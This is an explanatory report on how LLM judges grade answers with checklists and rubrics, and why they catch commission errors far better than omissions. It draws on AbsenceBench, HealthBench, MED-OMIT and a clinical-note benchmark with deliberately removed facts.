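# Checklist and rubric grading as a way to catch omissions in answers

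## Why a grader can miss what an answer leaves out

Checklist and rubric grading means marking an answer against requirements written beforehand, as teachers have long done with exams. In AI research, a language model often produces both the answer and the mark. Researchers call the model that does the marking a judge, and they use judges because expert human graders are slow and expensive. The simplest kind, the holistic judge, reads the whole answer under one prompt and returns one overall verdict or score. It tends to grade what the answer contains and overlook what is missing, which is one reason to give a judge a checklist instead.

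Suppose a user writes that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks what to do about a sprained ankle. The answer recommends rest and ice, suggests paracetamol for the pain, and describes the signs that should send her to a doctor. All of this is correct, but the answer doesn't warn her about ibuprofen, which many people would take for a sprain and which raises the risk of serious bleeding in someone on warfarin. A grader that checks the answer sentence by sentence finds no errors and may well give it full marks.

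### Omissions and commission errors

An omission is something the answer should contain but does not, such as the missing warning. A commission error is a statement in the answer that is false, altered or unsupported. If the answer had instead said "ibuprofen is fine as long as you take it with food", that would be a commission error, and about as dangerous for the patient.

To mark down either answer, a judge has to know that ibuprofen and warfarin are a bad combination. The second version mentions ibuprofen, which prompts the judge to check, but in the first the judge has to think of ibuprofen unprompted, from among all the other things a good answer might have mentioned. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about patients. It argues that a contradiction can expose a factual error, whereas an answer that leaves out a dangerous drug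 interaction gives the patient no sign that anything is missing, and so no reason to look for it elsewhere.

No answer includes everything, so what counts as an omission depends on the standard for what an answer should include. DeLucia and colleagues collect several standards from the medical literature. Some researchers compare the answer with a reference answer, and others ask whether it addresses every part of the patient's question. The standard DeLucia and colleagues use themselves, taken from earlier work on clinical harm, is that an answer is incomplete when the missing information could lead a patient to an unsafe decision or delay necessary care. The warfarin answer arguably addresses every part of the question, because she asked about her ankle and got advice about it, but it fails the harm standard. Commission errors depend much less on the choice of standard, which is another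 reason they are easier to grade.

People have a related difficulty, known as selection neglect. When someone else has selected the evidence they see, they often fail to ask what that person withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game that tested this. A sender learns a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or stays silent, and a receiver guesses the number. Senders earn more when the guess is high, and receivers earn more when it is accurate. In theory, receivers should infer that a silent sender has a 1. A sender with a 5 will reveal it, so silence means 4 or less. A sender with a 4 will therefore reveal it too, and the same reasoning applies to 3 and then 2. In practice, senders revealed high numbers and stayed silent about low ones, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about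 the silence, at least when they got no repeated feedback.

The parallel with grading is loose, since nobody in the warfarin case is hiding anything. Trained reviewers may also do better than players in a game. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. Language models' weakness at catching omissions may therefore have its own causes.

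### AbsenceBench

The best-known test of that weakness is *AbsenceBench*, a benchmark introduced in June 2025 (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). The model receives a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and it has to list exactly the missing lines. The task doesn't involve judging quality, and a simple program could do it in linear time.

The benchmark has 4,302 such tasks, averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) for both copies together. The texts are poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software. The poems come from Project Gutenberg and run from 100 to 1,000 lines. The number sequences are synthetic lists in ascending, descending or shuffled order, with a fixed step between values. In the pull requests, the missing lines are always ones that the change added or deleted.

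The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision *P* (the share of listed lines that really are missing) and recall *R* (the share of missing lines that the model lists):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Precision has to be part of the score because a model could otherwise get perfect recall by copying out the whole original.

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and several Llama and Qwen models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 71.2%, when it could reason at length before answering, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed at 69.6%. No model scored above 40.0% on pull requests. Mixtral-8x7B averaged 14.7%, although it has a perfect score at the same length on the needle-in-a-haystack test, which involves finding an out-of-place sentence in a long text.

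To test whether omissions were the problem, Fu and colleagues reversed the task for three of the models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick). Instead of deleting lines, they inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset at the same rate. The models scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. Fu and colleagues report an average drop of 56.9% on omissions compared with insertions. They also give this figure for the comparison with the needle-in-a-haystack test, so its exact basis is a little unclear, but the published scores suggest that it means percentage points. On poems and pull requests, the three models average about 39% for omissions, some 55 points lower than for insertions. The insertion test did not include number sequences.

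Long reasoning helped only modestly. For the two models that could run with and without it, the gain was 7.9%, and it used about 8,000 extra tokens per task. Performance also fell when fewer lines were missing. This may be partly arithmetic, since each false alarm lowers precision more when there is less to find. Still, a grader most needs to catch a single omission in an almost complete answer.

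### The explanation from attention

Fu and colleagues suspect the Transformer, the architecture behind these models. In a Transformer each token gathers information from the others through attention. It sends out a query vector *q*, compares it with a key vector *k*ᵢ for every token *i* that it can see, and takes a weighted sum of their value vectors *v*ᵢ:

output = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*)

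Here *d* is the dimension of the key vectors, and the weights *a*ᵢ add up to one. An inserted line adds unusual terms to this sum, but a deleted line adds none, so it leaves no key for a query to match.

In AbsenceBench, the deleted line still has attention keys in the original copy, but the gap in the second copy has none. A query for the line's counterpart has no match there, so its attention weights, which must add up to one, go to other tokens. A model can presumably learn to treat that pattern as a sign that something is missing, but nothing in the text marks the gap.

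To test the idea, the researchers put a marker wherever they had deleted something. When the marker was the words "missing line" in angle brackets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. A row of underscores helped somewhat less. The average relative gain across both markers was 35.7%.

That is a large effect for such a small change, and it fits the attention explanation, but it would fit others too. The marker also shows how many gaps there are and where each one is, which would help any reader who had trouble keeping their place in two long documents. Fu and colleagues call the attention explanation an initial hypothesis.

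### Retests on newer models

A May 2026 rerun of AbsenceBench makes it harder to see the failure as built into the architecture. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a coding agent could rebuild published benchmarks from a description, and AbsenceBench was one of its five cases. With the original prompts, Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences. A language model should not be able to score that high if attention could not register gaps at all.

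The results aren't directly comparable with the 2025 scores. Pooled F1 was 71.3% on the first full run and reached 96.1% only after the team split the work into chunks, added checks on the output and reran the chunks that failed. Pull requests remained hard, with an F1 of 44.7%. The model found 99.9% of the missing lines there, but it listed about 13 lines per task when fewer than 4 were missing, so its precision was only 28.8%. With a more generic prompt, it listed 26 lines and F1 fell to 23.4%. Reporting so many omissions that don't exist would be a serious fault in a grader too, because a grader that complains about every answer doesn't help identify the incomplete ones.

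*The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to AbsenceBench that shares three of its authors, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and other models on both the omission and the insertion task. It mainly studied damaged text, such as a poor scan in which stray spaces break up the words. Moderate damage hurt the three named models more than extreme damage did, and the drop in performance was larger for omissions than for insertions. Extra reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 find missing lines in legal contracts, but it mostly made no difference for Gemini 3.0 Flash and sometimes made its results worse.

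None of these models was released in 2026. The AbsenceBench site, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed 14 models in June 2026, led by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 71.2%. The 2025 scores are therefore weak evidence of how well current flagship models compare two documents, and the problem may well be gone on poems and number lists.

### Why a grader cannot mark the gap

Even a perfect score on AbsenceBench would not show that a model can catch omissions when grading, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. The models they test see the original next to a copy with lines removed, and look for those exact lines. A judge reading the warfarin answer has no complete version to compare it with, and the missing advice could be worded in many ways.

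The repair with markers does not carry over either. To insert "missing line" in the right place, someone must already know that a line is missing and where it belongs, which is what the grader is supposed to find out. Fox and colleagues make this objection about judges that check clinical notes against the transcript of a consultation. Unlike the judge in the warfarin case, such a judge has a source to consult, but it still has no indication of where the omission is. They attribute the difficulty to the open question of whether anything is missing, which gives the model nothing to check. In their experiments, eight judge designs distinguished notes with an added or altered fact from intact versions far better than chance, but did little better than chance when the fact had been removed.

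Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, they asked models to review answer keys, or lists of every acceptable answer to a question. Some keys contained a planted wrong entry, and others lacked a correct one. The models caught the planted extras 6 to 7 times as often as the omissions. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the objections reviewers raised to keys with nothing wrong, leaves a margin of 0.30 for extras and 0.09 for omissions, and the confidence interval for omissions includes zero. Chen and colleagues explain the difference much as Fox and colleagues do: a reviewer can challenge an extra entry that is in the text, but has to redo the author's work to find a missing one.

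If that is right, a requirement written in advance could help a grader notice an unwritten sentence, as the marker did for a deleted line. A grader asked "Is anything missing from this answer?" has to think of ibuprofen by itself. "Does this answer warn against ibuprofen?" is a closed check, a question about one named element, so it tells the grader what to look for. The grader can then search the text for the warning and report that there isn't one. A grader that fails on the open question should therefore succeed on the closed one, given the same answer and no additional medical knowledge.

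## How checklist and rubric grading works

A checklist is a set of closed checks that someone writes before the grading starts. The judge marks each item as met or not met, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score. Items on a checklist usually count equally, while items on a rubric carry points. *RubricHub* (2026), which presents a dataset of machine-written rubrics, defines the rubric for a question *q* as a set of *N* criteria *c*ᵢ, each with a weight *w*ᵢ:

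*R*(*q*) = {(*c*₁, *w*₁), (*c*₂, *w*₂), …, (*c*ₙ, *w*ₙ)}, with *n* = *N*

An ordinary program can check some criteria, such as a word limit, but most omissions need a judge.

The definition doesn't specify who writes the criteria or what they base them on. These choices largely determine which omissions a scheme can catch, because the judge looks only for what is on the list.

### The Pyramid method

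The approach is older than language-model judges. In 2004, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method for grading summaries, which *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes as having two steps. Annotators first list every piece of information in the reference summaries, each of which is called a summary content unit. They then check whether the summary being graded contains each unit. Units that appear in more of the reference summaries have higher weights, and the score is the normalised sum of the weights of the units present.

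The second step is a series of closed checks. The first step takes more expertise, but *QAPyramid* (2024) points out that experts need to do it only once per dataset and can reuse the units for every new system.

A 2019 revision dropped the weights and no longer merged units with the same meaning. A fact mentioned in three reference summaries can therefore appear on the list three times, and a summary that omits it then fails three items. This preserves some of the effect of the old weights.

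It is harder to decide how large a unit should be. If one unit reads "avoid ibuprofen, because it raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin", and an answer gives the advice without the reason, two careful annotators could disagree about whether the unit is present. A 2023 revision required elementary units that need no further splitting, but *QAPyramid* calls even that definition ambiguous and proposes a more formal one based on question-and-answer pairs. Modern rubrics have the same problem whenever one item contains two requirements.

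### Items from general qualities

In *AutoChecklist*, Zhou and Tan (2026) reimplement ten published checklist methods in one software library and divide them by scope. Some methods write a new list for each question, and others use one shared list for a whole dataset. A shared list takes less work to produce, but it is unlikely to include details that matter for only a few questions, such as whether an answer mentions ibuprofen.

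*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses shared lists to grade summaries and dialogue. It starts from broad qualities such as coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and people divide each one into sub-dimensions. Fluency, for example, covers formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. The researchers allowed only human-chosen sub-dimensions because they found that when a language model chose them, it often departed from the benchmark's definitions, for instance by mixing up coherence and fluency.

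Each sub-dimension then gets a seed question for which "yes" is the good answer, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o expands the seeds in two ways. Diversification approaches the topic from another angle, for example by asking whether all the sentences are complete. Elaboration makes the seed more specific, for example by asking about the spelling of proper nouns. Both start from the original seeds, so the new questions stay fairly close to them.

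GPT-4o also filters the questions, removing those for which a "yes" would not indicate higher quality, those that belong under a different quality, and those that repeat others. The judge then answers the remaining questions in groups, and the score is the share of "yes" answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

Lee and colleagues mainly wanted different judges to agree more often, rather than to catch omissions. The comparisons with human judgement later in this report bear on how well they succeeded. "Completeness" under fluency means that sentences are complete, so the warfarin answer meets it, and that answer would also pass every other example question above.

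A checklist item makes an omission easy to catch only if it names the missing element, or comes close to naming it. The item "Does the answer include all the important safety information?" has a yes/no format, but it is still an open question because the grader has to work out what that information is.

Shared lists can be more specific when they draw on experience with earlier answers. Zhou and Tan include one method that turns reviewers' feedback into general questions, and another that extracts questions from people and models thinking aloud while evaluating. If reviewers kept complaining that answers left out drug interactions, the list might gain the item "Does the answer mention relevant drug interactions?" A judge grading an answer about warfarin would still need to know which drugs interact with it, but would have far less to search through.

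### Items from the instruction

A checklist written for a single question can be more specific. Cook and colleagues introduced a method for writing such checklists, TICK, in 2024. Xu, Ruis and colleagues reused its prompt in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They gave GPT-4-Turbo the user's instruction and asked it to write yes/no questions, where "yes" always meant the answer met a requirement. The questions could cover what the instruction explicitly asked for or what would be sensible in that field. The prompt called for two to eight questions in most cases, all very clearly relevant.

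Such a list should be good at catching requests that an answer doesn't address. If the woman on warfarin had also asked how long to stay off her feet, the model would have an obvious item to write. The ibuprofen warning is harder to catch because she didn't ask for it. It falls under sensible requirements for the field, so it gets on the list only if the model comes up with it.

The model may have a better chance of doing so than a holistic judge, because it is thinking about what any good answer needs, without a fluent answer to sway it. But a model that overlooks the interaction when answering the question may well overlook it again when writing the list. Asking for a concise list adds to the risk, because the less obvious items are the easiest to drop.

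Some evidence suggests that lists written this way are too coarse. Xu and colleagues gave them to a judge choosing between answers from closely matched models, to see whether its preferences would contradict one another less often. The lists made little difference, which the researchers attribute to a lack of detail. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that rubrics written from the question alone are usually more generic and less detailed than human ones. Examples of other rubrics helped somewhat. Retrieving relevant material for each question helped more and left fewer criteria missing, but it also produced more overlapping items.

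### Items from experts

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, applies doctors' knowledge to grading on a large scale. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, or about ten for each conversation, and a language model grades the answers.

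In HealthBench, each conversation has its own criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, as *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains. Every criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The completeness axis covers essential information that an otherwise accurate answer leaves out, such as a risk or a next step. Ravichandran and colleagues work for Synduct, the company whose medical assistant they were testing, so the scores they report for it deserve some caution, but that doesn't affect their account of the rubrics.

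In one example, a clinician writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse and that their oxygen is still dropping. The assistant suggests a drug regimen, oxygen and close monitoring, but not an emergency referral. A completeness item worth 5 points requires an early and clear referral, so the answer gets none of those points. It gets 5 points for relevance, for a total of 5 out of 10.

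Experts can also make an item very precise. Another rubric, for a haemophilia patient with an uncontrolled bleed, offers 8 points for recommending factor replacement (treatment with the missing clotting factor) and giving a specific dose. The assistant recommended the treatment and discussed the dosage but gave no figure, so it received no points for that item. A more general item would have missed this small omission. However, an answer that never mentioned factor replacement would have scored the same, whereas two separate items would have distinguished the two answers.

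*Rubricon* (2026) extends the approach beyond medicine, using expert-written rubrics for finance, law, consulting, physics and everyday consumer tasks as a standard for machine-written rubrics. The main practical drawback is that experts have to write the items before anyone can grade with them. HealthBench has physician-written rubrics for 5,000 conversations, but a new patient's question doesn't come with one. Experts can also forget to include items when they write a rubric.

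### Items from a source text

When the answer is a summary, the checklist can come from the text being summarised. In *CHECK-EVAL*, a separate method from the similarly named CheckEval, Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024) have a model read a text and write yes/no questions about its key points. A judge then checks whether the summary contains those points, and the score is the number present. For a passage on climate change, one question was whether the summary identified human activity as the main driver since the 1800s.

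Whether a checklist can catch omissions depends on where its questions come from. If the model draws them from the reference text and applies them to the candidate, it tests recall and can expose omissions. If it instead draws them from the candidate and checks them against the reference, it tests precision. This can catch an invented claim but not an omission, because a fact missing from the candidate never produces a question. A third version takes its questions from general criteria such as relevance, much as CheckEval does. Pereira and colleagues used this version on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, so their results there are weak evidence about the omission of particular facts.

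Even in the right direction, their prompt limits what the list can cover, with instructions to include the main concepts and avoid minor details. That makes sense for news, where a good summary has to leave most things out, but in medicine a detail that seems minor can change the diagnosis.

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) lists the facts first and judges their importance afterwards. It grades summaries of a patient's history that a model writes from a conversation between patient and doctor. GPT-4 extracts a list of separate facts from the conversation and decides whether the summary contains each one. If the patient reported "severe pain" and the summary only says "pain", the fact counts as omitted.

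GPT-4 then rates the importance of each fact in light of up to ten possible diagnoses. The penalty for omitting a fact is 1 if it is critical, 0.5 if important and 0.1 otherwise. In one example, a summary for a woman with fatigue left out her low haemoglobin (1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and three facts worth 0.1 each, including a trip to Vermont. The researchers note that the trip could be critical if a doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks transmit.

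To catch such cases, MED-OMIT also measures uniqueness. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis, and puts facts that point to the same underlying mechanism together. A fact in a group of size |*S*| gets a uniqueness score of 1/|*S*|. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only sign of a Listeria infection, its score is 1, however unlikely the infection is. Pain and swelling that both point to inflammation get 1/2 each, because a doctor who reads about one can still suspect inflammation. If the summary leaves out both, the two halves add up to a full penalty. The total for a summary takes the larger of importance *i* and the highest uniqueness score *u* for every omitted fact *f*:

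total penalty = Σ max(*i*(*f*), *u*₀(*f*), …, *u*ₖ(*f*))

Three doctors checked the method on 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with GPT-4 in 80.0% of cases about whether the summary had left a fact out, and in 89.3% about how important the fact was. The 80.0% is the fairer measure because the doctors judged omissions without seeing GPT-4's answers, whereas they saw its importance ratings first and changed them only if they disagreed. Some of the disagreement about omissions may come from the strict rule about partly missing facts.

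Schumacher and colleagues also compared their scores with ROUGE and BERTScore, two standard measures of how closely a text resembles a reference. They found no significant correlation for summaries by GPT-4. A summary can apparently resemble the reference closely and still lack important facts.

In the warfarin case, there is no source text containing the warning for Check-Eval or MED-OMIT to use, because the woman's question doesn't mention it. Someone could write a reference answer, but a checklist built from it would lack anything missing from that answer. Clinical notes have a similar limit, because if the doctor never asked about allergies, the conversation contains no allergy fact for the summary to omit.

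### Items from candidate answers

The list writer can also compare two answers and look for what the better one includes that the other lacks. If one answer to the woman warns against ibuprofen and the other doesn't, the omission is easy to see. This is much like the task in AbsenceBench, where a model is given a fuller text alongside an incomplete one.

When a model writes rubric items by comparing two answers, the items depend on its instructions. *QUBRIC* (2026) gives a model a stronger and a weaker answer and turns whatever the weaker one lacks into a critical item. Each item has to contain the concrete details, so that the judge doesn't need its own knowledge of the subject. *OpenRubrics* (2025) also compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, but declares an item invalid if it refers to concrete facts, names or topics, because the items are meant to be principles that apply to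 any response. From the same pair of answers, *QUBRIC* could produce "warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin", while *OpenRubrics* would need something more general, like "addresses relevant safety risks". The judge would then still have to work out which risks the answer should mention.

*SibylSense* (2026) includes a baseline prompt that falls between these approaches. It tells a model to find mistakes or omissions that recur across several pairs in the rejected answers but not in the preferred ones. The focus on omissions is useful, but the resulting rubric must also leave out facts specific to one question.

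All of these comparisons have trouble with an element that neither answer contains. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), for example, asks for two to six items that the preferred answer satisfies strictly more than the rejected one. If neither answer warns about ibuprofen, there is no difference to turn into an item. The same happens if both do, and a later answer without the warning can then pass. *QUBRIC* avoids that second case by treating content common to both answers as probably essential. *Support Vector Rubrics* has a partial remedy, in which a model writes a plausible but worse version of a good answer. Removing the warning from that version could create the missing difference, but only if the good answer included the warning.

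Some designs give omissions even less attention. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026), a paper on training research agents, limits each update to five rubric items and excludes any that apply equally to all the answers. Its penalty items are meant to target active mistakes, not missing features. An answer can still lose credit for an omission, but only if the rubric has a positive item for the missing content.

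A checklist can also draw on the single answer being graded. In *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges*, Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy (2025) have a model outline both the instruction and the answer, then write two lists. One is based on the outline of the instruction and the text of the answer, and the other on the outline of the answer and the text of the instruction. Items based on the answer will tend to concern things it already discusses, so any help with omissions has to come mainly from the instruction. The judge then answers a selection of the items and gives an overall verdict. No formula ties the verdict to the items, so the judge could identify a serious omission and still prefer the answer.

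### From verdicts to a score

With equal weights, the score is the share of items met:

score = items met / total items

HealthBench uses points, some of which may be negative. As Ravichandran and colleagues set it out, the score divides the points earned by the sum of the positive points available, and then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1:

score = min(1, max(0, points earned / positive points available))

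Penalties lower the points earned but do not count towards the points available. An answer that meets every positive item and avoids every penalty therefore scores 1.

Here is a small rubric for the warfarin question, with point values chosen for illustration:

| Item | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen with warfarin | 10 | Not met |
| Recommends rest and ice | 5 | Met |
| Suggests paracetamol for pain | 4 | Met |
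| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | Met |

The answer meets three of the four items, so its unweighted score is 3/4 = 0.75. With points, it earns 12 out of 22, or 0.55. The omission lowers both scores, but it lowers the weighted one more because the missing warning was the most important item. If the rubric's author had forgotten the warning too, the answer would score 12/12 = 1.00. Weighting would not help, because the rubric would have no item to assign the 10 points to.

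Weights can also change which of two answers scores higher. Suppose a second answer warns about ibuprofen and recommends rest and ice, but omits paracetamol and when to see a doctor. Without weights, it scores 2/4 = 0.50, below the first answer. With weights, it scores 15/22 = 0.68 and ranks above the first answer, which is surely the better result for someone on warfarin.

A rubric can penalize an omission even more heavily by counting it twice. The haemophilia rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first two sentences, and deducts 10 if the answer doesn't direct the user to emergency help at all. The assistant missed the 10 points and also received the deduction. If the warfarin rubric had a matching penalty, the answer would fall from 12 points to 2, and its score from 0.55 to 0.09.

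Researchers disagree about whether a rubric should include both a criterion and its inverse. A prompt in *RubricBench* (2026) sorts items into essential, important, optional and pitfall criteria, and describes the pitfalls as the inverse of the essential ones. In its example for a request for five bullet points, one item checks that there are exactly five, and a pitfall covers more or fewer than five. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* forbids such pairs. Counting an omission twice is a reasonable way to stress a dangerous one, but if the rubric's author does it by accident, a missing bullet point may count for more than intended.

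Because of clipping, further omissions don't lower the score once an answer reaches the bottom of the scale. The haemophilia answer earned 7 points for mentioning fluids and lost 10 for omitting the emergency advice, so its total was −3 out of a possible 25 and its final score was 0. If it had also left out the fluids, its total would have been −10 and its final score would still have been 0. MED-OMIT has no such floor because it keeps adding penalties, but its totals are harder to compare across conversations, since a long conversation contains more facts to leave out.

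### What it takes to catch an omission

A checklist catches the missing warning only if the list names the warning, the judge marks that item as unmet, and the failed item changes the result. How people use the score determines what counts as a change. If a pass requires 0.70, the warfarin answer passes without weights and fails with them, although the list and the judge's verdicts are the same.

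Suppose the list names 80% of the omissions that matter, the judge correctly marks 90% of those as unmet, and half of the correct verdicts change the result. These figures are invented, but they show how the losses accumulate:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36

Such a scheme would act on only 36% of the important omissions, even though its judge is right 90% of the time. A perfect judge would raise that to only 40%. Keeping the original judge but improving the weights so that 90% of its correct verdicts count would raise it to about 65%. Better judging and scoring could not raise it above 80%, because the other 20% of the important omissions are not on the list.

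The multiplication works only if each probability is conditional on the step before it. The 90% must be the judge's accuracy on omissions that the list names, and the 50% must apply to omissions that the judge has already marked correctly. Figures from separate studies may not meet these conditions. An obvious omission is probably more likely to get onto the list, easier to judge and worth more points, while an obscure one could do badly at all three steps. A scheme that averages 36% could therefore catch nearly every missing emergency referral but almost no unusual drug interactions.

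## Experiments with facts removed on purpose

To measure how often a judge misses omissions, researchers need texts with known omissions. They can make these by deleting a fact from a complete text. Fox and colleagues did this with clinical notes, then gave the notes to holistic judges, a checklist judge and judges that made closed checks. Comparing the results helps separate three possible failures: the checklist leaves out the fact, the judge checks it wrongly, or the final score doesn't reflect a correct verdict.

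The notes are like those written by AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's record of it. Omissions seem to be the scribes' most common error. In three human audits that Fox and colleagues cite, they made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* provides similar evidence for AI summaries of patients' charts. When the ten physicians in that study reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

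The authors have a commercial interest in the results. They build evaluation tools at Composo, which runs a judge of this kind in its product, and they designed the closed-check method they recommend. Sebastian Fox, the lead author, is the physician who did most of the human checking. The team has released the note pairs, the prompts and most of the judgements, so other researchers can test the claims.

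### Making a note with one known gap

The team audited 98 clinician-written notes from public datasets of medical consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57, a set of British consultations with actors as patients, and 7.1 in ACI-Bench, a set of simulated American ones. The exact counts don't mean much, because a single model did the audit to a strict standard and the PriMock57 notes are terse by design. Still, a test that used these notes as its answer key would contain many errors.

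The team therefore started from the transcripts. A model read each transcript, without seeing any note, and wrote a fact sheet with one fact per entry, each with a supporting quotation. Three more model calls checked whether the transcript supported the facts, whether they mattered clinically, and whether anything had come from outside the transcript. Each sheet got one revision, and the team dropped any sheet that still had serious problems.

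The team tested this process on consultations they had written themselves, with accompanying fact sheets. On the 27 consultations that passed the checks, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts. Its lists were also much longer, averaging 42.4 required facts against 24.1 in the human-written ones. The team kept only the facts without which a competent clinician would consider the note deficient, and models then repaired the reference notes to match. Of the 98 repaired notes, 17 still failed the strictest check.

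Deleting a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts in the repaired notes (574 of 1,791) appeared in more than one place. When the team tried to remove a fact completely, only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification by two models from different families. The most common problems in failed attempts were that the fact remained somewhere in the note or that the note no longer read naturally.

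They used this problem to grade the omissions by how much of the fact remains in the note. Suppose a note records a penicillin allergy in the history and again in the plan. Deleting both mentions is a complete removal. Deleting only the first leaves a restatement trace, because the plan still states the allergy in full. If only part of the statement remains, such as "allergy discussed", the note has a fragment trace.

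The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a flawed note and its intact version. The main tests use 495 of them. In 293 pairs the flawed note lacks a fact (150 complete removals, 86 fragment traces and 57 restatement traces), and in the other 202 it has an added or altered fact. The pairs share 112 intact notes, one for each consultation.

### Grading severity

Each deleted fact also has a severity grade. A fact is critical if losing it could change what the next clinician does or remove a safety net, supporting if losing it only weakens the record, and peripheral otherwise. A grader who is unsure between two grades chooses the lower one.

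Models don't agree on severity without written instructions. Two models that graded the same 171 items gave the same grade 66% of the time, but they would have matched on about 59% by chance, given how often each used each grade. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two models scored only 0.177. With a written rubric, two models from different families reached 0.662 on 683 items. Since the second comparison used other models and more items, the rubric may not account for all of the improvement.

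Human grades were reasonably close to the models'. Fox graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades and gave 14 the same grade. A clinician not involved in the study used the same rubric to grade 12 findings from a companion study and matched the models on nine. Neither grader ever differed from the models by more than one grade. However, Fox agreed with only three of the models' seven "critical" grades, so the models may be too generous with that category, which the team's best use of the closed checks depends on.

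### Results for eight holistic judges

The main judge was GPT-5.4, run without extended reasoning and with its answers capped at 1,024 tokens to match the cost and speed limits of judges in everyday use. The team built eight designs by combining three two-way choices. The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note once, or eight times with the results combined.

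The main measure is paired discrimination, which is how often the judge scores the flawed note below its intact twin, with ties counting as half:

paired discrimination = P(flawed < intact) + ½ P(flawed = intact)

A judge that guesses scores 0.5. So does a judge that gives both notes the same score every time.

The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because half the designs were not instructed to look for omissions. But the four that were still scored only 0.539 to 0.634 on omissions, compared with 0.792 to 0.939 on added or altered facts. The best of these four gave the incomplete note a lower score in 43% of pairs and the same score in another 41%.

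All the commission pairs came from an earlier stage of construction, so some of the gap could reflect a difference between batches. When the team used only the newer omission pairs, the best design's gap grew slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329. The same design scored 0.827 on MEDEC, a separate dataset in which physicians labelled errors in clinical texts, so the strong result on commission errors doesn't depend on the team's own pairs, but there is no equivalent outside check for omissions.

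In real use, a judge must decide whether to flag a single note without a complete version to compare it with. The relevant measures are then the detection rate, which is the share of notes with an omission that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of complete notes that it flags. The two yes/no designs that covered completeness flagged 40.3% and 42.3% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the complete ones. The best of the scoring designs had 8.3% detection and 6.5% false alarms, a difference small enough to be noise.

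The weakness was less severe in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the team tried on two of the designs. It still did far better on commission errors (0.951 and 0.961) than on omissions (0.551 and 0.683). But with the completeness design, it flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms between 0.9% and 3.6% across three runs, which is a weak but real signal. Users can't turn Gemini's reasoning off completely, so either the model or the extra reasoning could explain the improvement.

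Other studies that Fox and colleagues cite mostly agree. Dahlberg and colleagues (2026) found that, in three languages, a clinical judge reacted about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications. Hussain and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in mental-health chatbots, but their measure depends on how common each type of error is.

### Rewording, voting and prompt optimisation

The better option for each of the three design choices helped only a little. Adding completeness to the instructions raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.052 on average. Using a score instead of yes/no raised it by 0.053, and judging eight times instead of once raised it by 0.036. None of these changes made the judge reliable on single notes. Broader instructions, for example, increased both detection and false alarms.

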